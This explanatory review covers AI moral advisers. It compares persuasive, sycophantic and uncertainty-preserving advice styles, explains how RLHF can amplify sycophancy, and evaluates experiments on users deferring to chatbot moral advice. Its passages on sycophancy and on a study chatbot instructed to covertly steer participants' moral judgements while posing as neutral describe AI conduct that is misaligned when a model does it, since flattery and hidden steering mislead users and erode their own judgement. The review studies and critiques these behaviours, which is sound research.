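# How the advice style of AI moral advisers affects users' moral stance and reflection

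## What is an AI moral adviser, and what is meant by its style?

An AI moral adviser is a language model that someone uses for help in deciding or judging a moral question. A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that has learned from a large body of text to write replies in ordinary language. Philosophers mostly use an older and wider term, "artificial moral advisor" (AMA), for any software that gives moral advice. Even a general chat assistant becomes a moral adviser when a user asks it what they ought to do. People increasingly turn to language models for everyday decisions, according to *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026).

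Advice style is the conversational strategy an adviser follows, as distinct from the verdict it gives. For example, two advisers may agree about what the user should do, but one argues for it while the other praises the user for having already recognized it. The strategy could affect both the user's final moral stance and how much the user reflects before reaching it.

### One dilemma in three styles

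Suppose a user learns, a few weeks before a close friend's wedding, that the friend's fiancé has been unfaithful. The friend doesn't appear to know, and the user must decide whether to tell her beforehand. The user describes the situation to a language model and adds that they would rather stay out of it.

A persuasive style is meant to move the user towards a stance that the adviser or its designer has chosen. For example, the adviser might reply, "Tell her this week, because she is about to make a promise without knowing the one fact that could change her mind."

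An adviser with a sycophantic style sacrifices accuracy or sound judgement to tell users what they want to hear, for example, "Staying out of it shows how much you respect her, and your instincts are exactly right."

An uncertainty-preserving style helps the user examine the unresolved question without pressing for an answer. An adviser using this style might say, "She may have a claim to know before she marries, and you may be the wrong person to tell her. Which of those troubles you more, and what would you need to find out?" The idea of helping people "stay with the uncertainty" comes from *Staying with the Uncertainty*, a study that compared several uncertainty-preserving styles with persuasive and sycophantic ones.

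Each of these styles can accompany different verdicts. The persuasive adviser could have argued just as hard for silence, on the grounds that the confession is the fiancé's to make. The sycophantic adviser would have favoured telling her if the user had written that they badly wanted to. An uncertainty-preserving adviser can even say that the case for telling looks somewhat stronger, as long as it leaves the user to test that claim. But a reply without a verdict is not necessarily uncertainty-preserving. "Whatever you choose is valid", for example, gives the user nothing to examine. If an experiment compares a persuasive adviser who favours telling with a sycophantic adviser who favours silence, any difference in their effects could come from the style or the verdict.

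Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) insist in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreement with the user is not enough to show sycophancy. An adviser may properly endorse a user's silence if the user has good reasons for it. The endorsement is sycophantic if it depends on what the user wants to hear rather than on those reasons, and a single reply will often not reveal which it depends on.

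### What the first proposals were meant to improve

Philosophers proposed designs for moral advisers well before any software could hold the conversation above. Citing the limits of human moral psychology, Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, imagined a program that would monitor the user's surroundings and bodily state, point out biases, and advise on the right action according to the user's own values. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, quotes the program's procedure at length. The user picks values from a list and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. The program then rates how far each possible action upholds or compromises each value, on a scale from 1 to −1, adjusts the ratings by the weights, and recommends the action that scores highest.

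The simplest way to do this is with a weighted sum: score = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, where w is the weight of a value and u is the rating of the action on that value. Two values from the list are autonomy (not being paternalistic towards others) and non-malevolence (not harming others). With made-up numbers, telling the friend might rate 1 on autonomy and −0.5 on non-malevolence, since the news will hurt, while silence might rate −1 and 0.5. A user who weights autonomy at 1 and non-malevolence at 0.5 gets 0.75 for telling and −0.75 for silence. With weights of 0.2 and 1, the totals are −0.3 for telling and 0.3 for silence, so the advice changes. The verdict does depend on the user's values, as Savulescu and Maslen wanted. But the ratings already assume answers to much of what makes the decision morally difficult. For example, part of what the user was unsure about is whether silence spares the friend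 any harm or only postpones it.

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) developed the idea and was more explicit about the failings such an adviser should correct. People often lack the time or attention to gather the relevant facts. In the paper's opening example, someone who cares about the environment throws a cup into the wrong bin because they do not know what it is made of or where the rubbish goes. People's intuitions also pull them away from principles they sincerely hold, and weakness of will can stop them from acting on their judgements. Giubilini and Savulescu modelled their adviser on philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, their adviser would start from the principles of the person it advises.

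They also expected it to make people think. Advice that follows from a user's principles will sometimes seem wrong to the user, which gives them a reason to revise either the principle or the intuition. Philosophers call the resulting fit between principles and particular judgements "reflective equilibrium". In one of their examples, a user who has asked for strictly utilitarian advice is told they should give away much of their income, and might decide to give a third rather than a half, or abandon utilitarianism.

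Klincewicz doubted that this would improve the people who most needed improving. In his example, a man named John sees a police officer abusing a Chinese person and does not report it because of a prejudice he thinks is justified. An adviser tied to John's values would tell him that fairness calls for a report, but John would convince himself that fairness does not apply here. Klincewicz instead proposed a program that offers arguments from moral theories such as Kantianism and utilitarianism, and he saw people's sometimes undue trust in automated systems as an advantage. This is a persuasive style, and an uncomfortable one, because users persuaded through undue trust are not persuaded by the argument itself. Giubilini and Savulescu themselves ended up hoping for "a moral adviser and perhaps even persuader".

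*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) argues that an adviser that only applies the user's own principles risks becoming an echo chamber and leaves the user out of the deliberation. Some authors therefore prefer a Socratic adviser, which questions the user and offers considerations. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) adds that this support should be withdrawn gradually. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) keeps the personal approach but drops the fixed list of values. Its hypothetical adviser is a language model that developers would tune on a person's own writings and past choices so that it could infer values that shift over time. The paper leaves open whether this is technically feasible.

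### How training can reward agreement

A language model can become sycophantic, without its developers intending it, through a common stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score replies so that the gap between two scores predicts the raters' choice. Developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed the effect of this training when the user holds a false belief. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If agreeing replies score higher on average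 than correcting ones, even light training makes agreement more common. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user pushed a wrong answer, and found that agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Picking the top-scoring reply from a larger batch increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

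How strongly raters favour agreement is less certain. An early analysis, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters preferred, although the preference model also rewarded truthfulness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement in three datasets. The share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (crowdworkers), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes by users of an open platform) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (annotators in five countries). The gaps were larger for contested moral and interpersonal claims, a category that includes the wedding question, at 14.7, 19.6 and 3.3 points. So the mechanism is sound,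 but how much sycophancy it produces depends on who does the rating and what they rate.

### What a conversation can change

The user's stance is their answer to the moral question. Researchers can measure it as a choice between telling and staying silent, or as a rating, for instance from 0 (staying silent is right) to 10 (telling is right). Stance change is the difference between the user's answers before and after the conversation.

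Either format can miss a third option, such as the user deciding to give the fiancé a week to tell her himself. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) classes an option as a compromise when it keeps at least one central aim of each side, and as a reframing when it changes the problem, for example by bringing in a new principle or a person the original description left out. Finding such an option may be the most useful progress a user can make, but a forced choice between telling and staying silent will not record it.

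Confidence is how sure the user is of their stance. It needs its own question because a stance rating of 5 could come from someone who is certain that the reasons balance or from someone who doesn't know what to think.

Reflection is the user's own weighing of reasons, alternatives and other people's claims. Quality of engagement is how fully the user takes part in thinking the question through during the conversation, and studies measure it in different ways. The two probably go together usually, but not always. A user may write long messages that only repeat the first one, or say little and do most of their thinking after the conversation.

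Two users might both begin at 3, leaning towards silence, and both end at 3. The first received the flattering reply and considered nothing new, but their confidence rose from 60 to 90 per cent. The second realised that the friend may already know, noticed that some of their reluctance was fear of an awful conversation, and asked what the friend would want if she could choose. They still think that the fiancé should have the first chance to speak, but their confidence dropped to 50 per cent. Stance change is zero for both, so it does not show which of them thought better. A larger change would not show this either, because a user can move from 3 to 8 simply on the adviser's recommendation, without judging the reasons (moral deference). Confidence is also an unreliable guide, since careful thought lowered it here but could just as well have raised it.

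We can call the second user's thinking better without agreeing on what they should do. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, name ignorance, confusion and bias as sources of error in moral judgement, and a person can have less of each without having settled the question. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, offer two more concrete signs of poor reasoning about a dilemma: naming at most one person with a stake in the outcome, and committing to an action without stating anything unknown. They looked for these signs in language models' written reasoning on 100 everyday dilemmas. With the original instructions, the first fault appeared in up to 31 per cent of cases and the second in up to 72 per cent, depending on the model. Asking the models to list stakeholders and uncertainties before deciding reduced the first to below 1 per cent and the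 second to between 1 and 24 per cent. They did not test whether the same checklist would identify good reflection in people, who can list stakeholders without caring about them.

### When there is a right answer

In hard dilemmas, researchers can rarely judge an adviser by whether it brought the user closer to the correct answer. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, concludes that such cases often have no single correct moral answer, because reasonable people can reasonably disagree, which philosophers call reasonable pluralism. Even so, of the 69 papers it surveyed on the moral competence of language models, 52 compared the models' judgements with some reference answer, and only 10 asked whether a judgement fell within acceptable bounds. A reference answer is often just what a group of annotators thought. Even if most of them would tell the friend, someone who knows her well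 and stays silent for reasons to do with her has not necessarily made a mistake. A language model's own verdict is a poor substitute because, as *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* argues, it depends partly on how the researcher asks for it.

Some moral questions have clear answers, even within hard dilemmas. The user should not demand money from the fiancé for staying silent, or invent a second affair to make the story more convincing. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore wanted basic "moral filters" to stop their adviser from recommending killing or theft, though they admitted rare exceptions. Galatolo and colleagues reply that drawing such a line already means taking a moral position. They are right, but they also treat "maximise the suffering of others" as plainly inadmissible, so their objection concerns where to draw the line, not whether to draw one. Even a pluralist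 adviser can correct factual mistakes, such as the user confusing the fiancé with his brother.

An uncertainty-preserving style suits the question of whether to tell the friend because there are good reasons on both sides. If the same user asked whether to blackmail the fiancé, an adviser that explored the appeal of each option would be giving bad advice, even if it prompted a lot of reflection.

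## Do people follow moral advice from AI, and do its reasons matter?

There is good evidence that people usually shift their moral judgements towards what a language model recommends, at least in hypothetical cases. Two experiments compared recommendations with and without an argument, and neither found that the argument made people more likely to follow the advice. Some researchers infer that people defer to the model instead of judging its reasons, but this inference is less well supported than it seems.

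### Contradictory advice from an early chatbot

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). It argued for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others, although the questions differed only in wording. In an online experiment, each participant read one of six of these answers, three for the sacrifice and three against, and then judged a version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, someone can divert a runaway trolley heading for five people onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop the trolley by pushing a large stranger into its path.

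Participants who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than those who read an argument against it, and in the bridge version the advice reversed the majority view. It made little difference whether participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT or a "moral advisor", though the "moral advisor" may have had somewhat more influence in the bridge version (p = 0.054).

Participants also underestimated this influence. Asked about their own judgement, 80 per cent said they would have made the same one without the advice, but only 67 per cent thought this was true of other participants. The judgements they imagined making without advice still differed depending on which advice they had read, in most comparisons by about as much as their real judgements did, which suggests that they had not been able to set the advice aside.

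The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had announced this rule in advance, and it makes sense for studying advice that people have understood. However, the advice may have made more of an impression on the people who remembered it, so its influence on everyone else could be smaller.

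Later studies found similar effects with other dilemmas, with some exceptions. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found in two studies with 1,925 participants in total that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. Decisions based on negative emotions were especially resistant to ChatGPT's advice. Participants who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, whether the advice came from ChatGPT or an expert, but trust in AI did not predict influence.

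*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) compared AI and human advice in four experiments and found no meaningful difference between them. The first used nine sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming someone would save others. Advice to respect the moral rule against harm made participants more likely to do so, but utilitarian advice, which favours the best overall outcome, had little effect. In twenty everyday dilemmas, altruistic and egoistic advice both changed decisions. In another experiment, participants decided before they saw any advice, and many changed their decision when the advice opposed it.

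### Does the adviser's reputation matter?

If people follow advice because they regard the adviser as an authority, a more credible adviser should influence them more. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this in the first two of their three studies, using everyday conflicts between self-interest and the interests of others. In one conflict, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds the laptop could sell for $300 online.

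In Study 1, 189 participants read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Some participants saw the advice under the model's name, and others under that of "Frederick Shields", supposedly a philosopher with a PhD. They then marked what should be done on a scale from −50 (the egoistic option) to 50 (the altruistic option). Answers were 13 to 15 points more egoistic after egoistic advice than after altruistic advice, and the difference between the two advisers was not statistically significant. Participants still rated the philosopher as more reliable, at 57.6 out of 100 against 51.1 for the model.

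Study 1 cannot establish that the two advisers are equally persuasive, although Landes and colleagues describe them that way. The published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −13 to 9 points for the difference in their influence, so one adviser could have been considerably more persuasive without the study detecting it.

Study 2 gives better evidence. Its 490 participants first answered one dilemma, either the laptop case or one about a used car, and then tried out an adviser called "AdviceAI". The researchers had instructed the model to give useful advice to half the participants and advice that only looked useful to the other half. When one participant in the second group asked about teammates who were not doing their share, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. After three exchanges with AdviceAI, all participants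 saw their original dilemma again with a competent piece of advice from Study 1, and answered a second time.

AdviceAI was no less persuasive after it had performed badly. Egoistic and altruistic advice differed in effect by about 24 points when it had performed well and 29 points when it had performed badly, and these figures did not differ significantly. Participants had clearly noticed the poor performance. Before the final piece of advice, they rated the bad adviser's quality at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the good one. The bad adviser's rating rose to about 1 after it gave sensible final advice. Participants seem to have responded mainly to the advice they were currently reading.

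The effects in Study 2 are probably larger than usual, because the researchers chose dilemmas in which the advice had already worked in Study 1. But the result still gives reason to worry that distrust won't protect users, because people can think poorly of an adviser and still move towards what it recommends.

### Conversations about real money

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested advice on a decision with money at stake. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the question in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, others did so with another participant, and a control group received no advice. The study had 572 participants, including those who acted as advisers.

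Average donations were £25.80 after a conversation with the model, £28.30 after one with a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was significant, and further analysis found weak to moderate evidence that the groups did not differ. Participants found the model's advice much more convincing than the human advice, but they did not donate more after receiving it.

This result is not evidence that people resist advice, because the AI adviser mostly affirmed what they were already doing. Landes and colleagues chose in advance which option their adviser would recommend, whereas Maier and colleagues let their advisers decide what to say. When asked to make the donation decision itself, the model gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it suggested an amount about 64 per cent of the time, averaging £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' average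 of £35.90. The model had adapted to the people it was advising, and it affirmed what they were doing in 87 per cent of conversations. Endorsing different people's existing plans will not move the group's average much, however closely people listen, so the study leaves open whether a firm recommendation would change donations.

### Advice without an argument

The early experiments could not show whether the recommendation or its supporting argument persuaded people, because participants received both together. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), in *Justification optional*, separated the two in a preregistered experiment with 1,269 participants. Each participant considered one sacrificial dilemma and received advice that either only recommended an option or also gave a short justification. The researchers also varied whether participants believed the advice came from a chatbot or a human moral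 adviser. Participants accepted advice with a justification no more readily than advice without one, regardless of the source.

Their explanation is that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. Both options in a sacrificial dilemma are awful, and a recommendation from anyone lets a person stop deliberating. On this account, chatbots worsen an existing problem by supplying advice on almost anything at any time. The 2025 preprint was titled *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, while the published title makes the weaker claim that such advice "can still influence" judgements. The later wording is better because finding no benefit from a short justification does not show that justifications never matter.

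In their third study, Landes and colleagues asked the same question about everyday dilemmas. All 663 participants answered a dilemma, used the competent version of AdviceAI, and then saw it recommend the egoistic option with good reasons, no reasons or bad reasons. In the laptop case, the good-reasons version pointed out what the extra $100 could pay for and said that the uncle would probably understand. The no-reasons version recommended selling for more and then neutrally restated the facts of the case, which kept the length similar. The bad-reasons version claimed, among other things, that laptops can become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

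Before the advice, participants given a bare recommendation or good reasons averaged 25.3, on the altruistic side of the scale. Afterwards they averaged 16.9, about 11 per cent of the way towards the egoistic end from where they started. The bare recommendation moved people by 6.9 points. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points for good reasons, which was not significantly different. Absurd reasons instead moved participants 6.9 points towards the altruistic option. The researchers had not predicted this reversal, so it needs replication.

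The reversal is hard to explain if people just want permission to stop thinking, because the squirrel version also told participants what to do. Landes and colleagues propose instead that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and follow it if nothing looks wrong. Wolff similarly concludes that people use advice as a shortcut to save effort. Part of his evidence is that participants who found advice more helpful were more likely to revise their decisions. This is consistent with a shortcut, but also with people finding the advice helpful because its reasons were good.

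### Why would deferring be a problem?

People defer to others all the time, and usually they are right to. Almost nobody, for example, can check for themselves who the last Byzantine emperor was. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) distinguishes deference from what it calls "inspiration", using the example of two friends deciding whether to go for a walk. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window so that she sees the rain herself. She learns the same fact either way. But if he only tells her, she is deferring to him, so her belief depends on his reliability and she would have to reconsider it if she found out that he was joking. Pointing at the window is inspiration, because once she has seen the rain, her belief no longer depends on whether he was serious.

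Several philosophers have argued that deferring to an adviser is a poor way to form moral beliefs, even when the adviser is right. Alison Hills argues that a person who accepts on someone's word that stealing from a friend is wrong may not understand why it is wrong, and so will struggle to judge the next case, which will differ in some way. Suppose the user from the wedding example tells her friend about the affair only because a chatbot recommended it. If she later hears an unconfirmed rumour about another friend's partner, she will have little way to decide what to do other than asking for advice again.

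Iskra Fileva objects to moral deference because she argues that members of a community have a duty to exercise their own moral judgement. A community that questions its moral authorities is more likely to notice when they are wrong, and someone who always defers leaves that questioning to everyone else. Roger Crisp and Robert Howell argue from virtue ethics, which holds that acting well includes acting for the right reasons and from a good character. On this view, a person who becomes vegan solely because a philosopher friend says so may behave well but does not appreciate what was wrong with their earlier behaviour, and gets no practice in working such things out.

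Deference has real drawbacks, but these arguments do not show that it is always a mistake. Fileva allows exceptions. If the user in the wedding example knows that her dread of an awful conversation is distorting her judgement, trusting a wise friend might be the most responsible thing she can do. The prediction that regular reliance on advice will weaken people's moral skills has so far rested largely on analogy, for instance with research linking habitual satnav use to poorer spatial memory. None of the experiments in this section followed people for long enough to test it.

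The philosophical objections also allow for advice that avoids most of these problems. An adviser can give reasons that users judge for themselves. It then matters much less whether the adviser is trustworthy, or whether a language model can care about truth. In another of the paper's examples, Rahij makes his usual joke that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her new article. It prompts her to think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake.

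*Rage against the authority machines* sets a demanding standard for an adviser that improves its user. The user should not only do the right thing, but also become more motivated to do what is right for its own sake and understand moral questions better. One way to check is to take the adviser away. If users go back to judging and acting as they did before, it has not improved them. The adviser must also seem credible enough that users think about its replies, but not so authoritative that they accept them without thinking.

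Advice style alone does not determine whether this standard is met. "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is a question, but it can work as an instruction. A flat assertion can make someone think if they treat it as a claim to test. The paper still favours a Socratic adviser, because questions and requests for clarification make this attitude more likely. That is probably right, but meeting the standard depends partly on the user, so a designer cannot guarantee it.

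### Did the participants defer?

Landes, Francis and Everett argue that if reasons had persuaded participants, good reasons should have moved them further than a bare recommendation. They found no significant difference, so they conclude that participants were deferring, though not blindly. But the result could be explained in several other ways.

Most importantly, participants may have supplied the reasons themselves. The no-reasons advice still restated that the uncle had offered $200 and that the laptop could fetch $300 online. Anyone who reads those prices next to a recommendation to sell for more can see the reason for it. The recommendation may have drawn attention to a consideration that participants had set aside too quickly, and they could then have weighed it for themselves. If so, stating the reason would add little, even for people who responded only to reasons.

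The good reasons may well have also been too weak to make a difference. In Study 1, participants rated the egoistic advice at 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice, and Study 3 used only egoistic advice. Study 3 therefore compared no reasons with reasons that many participants probably found unimpressive. A stronger argument, or one that raised a point they could not easily have thought of, might have moved them further.

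The estimate is also imprecise. A rough calculation from the published statistics puts the advantage of good reasons over no reasons at about 3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −1 to 7. At the upper end, adding good reasons would have doubled the effect of the recommendation.

Measuring stance change may also miss some of the effect of reasons. Participants who saw good reasons reported more rethinking than those who saw none. These self-reports are weak evidence, especially since people misjudge how much advice influences them. But if they were accurate, the reasons prompted more reflection without producing a significantly larger shift in stance, which can happen when someone considers an argument and finds it unconvincing.

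A related difficulty is that the scale did not measure confidence separately. An average that falls from 25 to 17 is still on the altruistic side, so some participants may have kept their view but become less sure of it after learning that an adviser disagreed. Landes and colleagues would count this as deference if participants gave the recommendation considerable weight as evidence, but it is a mild form and much less troubling than adopting a moral view entirely on someone else's word.

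Participants' responses to the absurd reasons show that they evaluated at least part of what they read. They moved away from the advice, towards altruism. The deference account says that the squirrels made participants stop trusting the adviser, which would explain no shift but not a shift in the opposite direction. Perhaps participants took the terrible argument as a sign that there was no better case for the egoistic option, which would be a judgement about reasons, though not a very careful one. Or perhaps people drift towards altruism when they answer the same question twice. The study had no group that answered twice without advice, so it cannot rule this out.

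*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that users pay attention to reasons. The researchers measured the values of 121 people, showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, and asked which adviser they would rather consult. The most common choice, at 40 per cent, was the adviser that argued from the values the participant prioritised but recommended the option those values seemed to oppose. The adviser that recommended the expected option but argued from other values trailed by about 10 percentage points, and the one that matched participants on both trailed by about 8. The researchers inferred the expected option from a questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the "opposing" recommendation. Choosing an adviser for its reasons also doesn't show that those reasons persuaded anyone. Still, the preference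 would be odd if participants cared only about the recommendation.

The deference account remains plausible. Two research groups, using quite different dilemmas, found no significant benefit from adding reasons, and people paid to answer a survey may well take shortcuts. The story of the rain suggests a more direct test. After participants have revised their judgements, researchers could reveal that a coin toss had decided which option the adviser recommended. Participants who had deferred would lose their grounds for the new view and should move back, while those who had seen a good reason for it could keep it. Researchers could ask participants to list the considerations on each side before and after the advice, to find out whether they supply their own reasons. They could also add a group that sees the reasons without any recommendation.

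## What happens when the adviser tries to persuade?

Besides recommending an option, a persuasive adviser can answer objections, choose arguments that suit the user, and return to its point several times. Two studies from April 2026 tested such advisers on moral questions, and in both, people's judgements moved in the direction the researchers had chosen. It is less clear how long these shifts last.

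### Five minutes with a chatbot that had a hidden aim

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to judge eight scenarios. In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated each scenario from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral) and how much punishment the person deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the scenario again. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the participant's rating. For the other four, a control chatbot discussed a harmless topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight scenarios again.

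The chatbot chose which way to persuade based on the participant's first rating. If the rating was above 5, the midpoint of the scale, the chatbot argued for a more lenient view, and if it was below 5, for a stricter one. At exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. So it nearly always argued against the participant's initial leaning, and it could push two participants in opposite directions about the same manager.

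| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 participants) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 participants) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control conversation (47 participants) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The effects were sizeable but did not grow, although Teng and colleagues describe them as large and growing. The paper reports values of Cohen's d, which expresses a change as a multiple of the standard deviation, of 0.74 to 1.58 just after the conversation and 1.04 to 2.07 two weeks later, but these are almost certainly mistaken. The rise from 3.19 to 4.44 is 1.25 points, and its p-value implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.6. The published d of 1.58 seems to be that standard deviation, and the other comparisons show the same pattern. Dividing each change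 by its standard deviation gives an effect of about 0.8 for the stricter direction, falling to 0.65 after two weeks, and about 0.6 at both times for the lenient direction. The paper's own tests found no significant difference between the ratings at the two times.

The chatbot had much less influence on punishment ratings, which shifted slightly just after the conversation (p = 0.026), but overall the effect had disappeared two weeks later. This may be because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to change only the immorality ratings. Even so, the result counts against the title's claim about "moral values", because someone whose values had become stricter would probably also want wrongdoers punished more severely.

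### Could the ratings have moved on their own?

Ratings are noisy. A participant who gives the manager an 8 may be in an unusually severe mood, so their next rating will probably be a little lower even if nobody argues with them. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. This is called regression to the mean. Because the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, regression alone would look just like successful persuasion.

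The steady control average does not rule this out, because the control scenarios included both high and low first ratings, so falls and rises could cancel each other out. The study's overall "persuasion index" has the same weakness. In the persuasion scenarios, a move in either direction counts as positive if the chatbot was arguing for it, but in the control scenarios, rises and falls offset each other.

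A supplementary analysis accounts better for regression to the mean. It splits the control scenarios by their first rating and compares them with persuasion scenarios that started on the same side of the midpoint. Just after the conversation, ratings had moved significantly more in the persuasion scenarios, both towards leniency (p = 0.045) and towards strictness (p = 0.008), so regression cannot easily explain the immediate shift.

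The evidence for a lasting shift is weaker. Over the following two weeks, control scenarios with high first ratings also fell significantly (p = 0.005), although no chatbot had argued for leniency. The persuaded ratings stayed the same, which Teng and colleagues take as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But if the control ratings were falling toward the persuaded ones, the difference the chatbot had made was shrinking. The paper does not report the most useful comparison, which would be between the first and last ratings in the matched groups.

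It is also unclear how much of the immediate effect came from persuasion. Someone who spends five minutes discussing the manager may soften a harsh judgement just from thinking about the case for longer, whereas the control participants spent that time on cats and dogs. A chatbot that discussed the scenario without favouring a direction would have been a better control. *Staying with the Uncertainty* compares persuasion with other ways of discussing the same question, but it uses simulated users.

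### A neutral manner is not neutrality

The researchers published the chatbot's instructions, which show how persuasion can look like help with reflection. They described the chatbot as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" but told it to influence the participant's rating subtly, without revealing the direction. The chatbot was to restate the scenario without judging it and ask for the reasons behind the rating. It was then to offer a comparison and one or two familiar principles, add considerations that favoured its side, and sum up where it and the participant agreed and differed. It had to end each turn with a question, stay respectful and be honest about uncertain facts, and it could not tell participants to change their rating.

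To make participants stricter, the chatbot raised considerations such as foreseeable harm and the duties of a person's role, and to make them more lenient, it raised motives, pressure and whether the harm could be undone. In the manager's case, it might ask a lenient participant how the promotion would affect colleagues who had worked harder, and a severe participant whether the manager's family had pressured him. Both are good questions, but choosing between them according to the participant's stance introduces a bias that the participant cannot see from a single conversation.

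Asking questions is therefore no evidence that an adviser is impartial. This matters for Socratic advisers, whose questions are supposed to leave the judgement to the user. Participants in this study may well have judged each consideration for themselves, but the chatbot selected which considerations they heard.

An adviser does nothing wrong by challenging a user's first view, as a good friend often does. To distinguish this from steering, researchers could pose as two users who lean in opposite directions on the same scenario, and compare the adviser's replies. Some differences wouldn't indicate steering, since the two users may have overlooked different things. It would be more suspicious if the adviser never told either user anything in favour of the view that user already held.

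Teng and colleagues conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, because participants rated the persuasive and control chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. But people can notice that someone is pressing a point and still like them, and the researchers did not report asking participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds.

### Models with a built-in moral theory

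An adviser could also influence people by reasoning from the same moral theory with everyone. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with two preregistered experiments. They built two versions of GPT-4o, one following deontological principles, which forbid some harmful acts even when they would produce a better outcome, and the other following utilitarian principles. A separate study checked that each version's replies fitted its theory. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the versions and gave their own judgement after each discussion.

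A person who rejects a harmful act may be following a rule against it, or may think that its benefits are too small. The researchers used process dissociation to separate these reasons. In ten of the dilemmas, the harmful act leads to the better overall outcome, so utilitarianism and deontology conflict. In the other ten, there is less reason for a similar act, so both theories reject it. The method assumes that a person judges by outcomes with probability U, and otherwise rejects harm on principle with probability D. If A is the share of harmful acts the person rejects when the theories agree, and C the share when they conflict, then U = A − C and D = C / (1 − U). Someone who rejects nine out of ten acts when the theories agree and five out of ten when they conflict has a utilitarian score (U) of 0.4 and a deontological score (D) of 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. The researchers then standardised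 the scores so that the overall average was zero.

In the first experiment, 124 participants answered the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a model a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. Among those who talked to the deontological model, the average deontological score rose from −0.23 to 0.60 and then fell to 0.37, so about 70 per cent of the shift remained. Among those who talked to the utilitarian model, the average utilitarian score rose from −0.24 to 0.60 and then fell to 0.44, so about 80 per cent remained. Neither model significantly changed the score for the opposing theory. The experiment had no group that answered the dilemmas without talking to a model, but repeated answering cannot explain why the two groups' scores changed differently.

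Lyu and colleagues infer that participants had internalised the principles. That is possible, but participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their previous answers, or an argument about one case, without becoming more deontological or utilitarian in general. Using new dilemmas at the final stage would have tested this.

The second experiment did look at new issues. Its 274 American participants either discussed the dilemmas with one of the models or answered them alone. Each model again moved people towards its own theory, by about 0.6 compared with the control group, and this time the deontological model also made them less utilitarian. All the participants then rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the death penalty.

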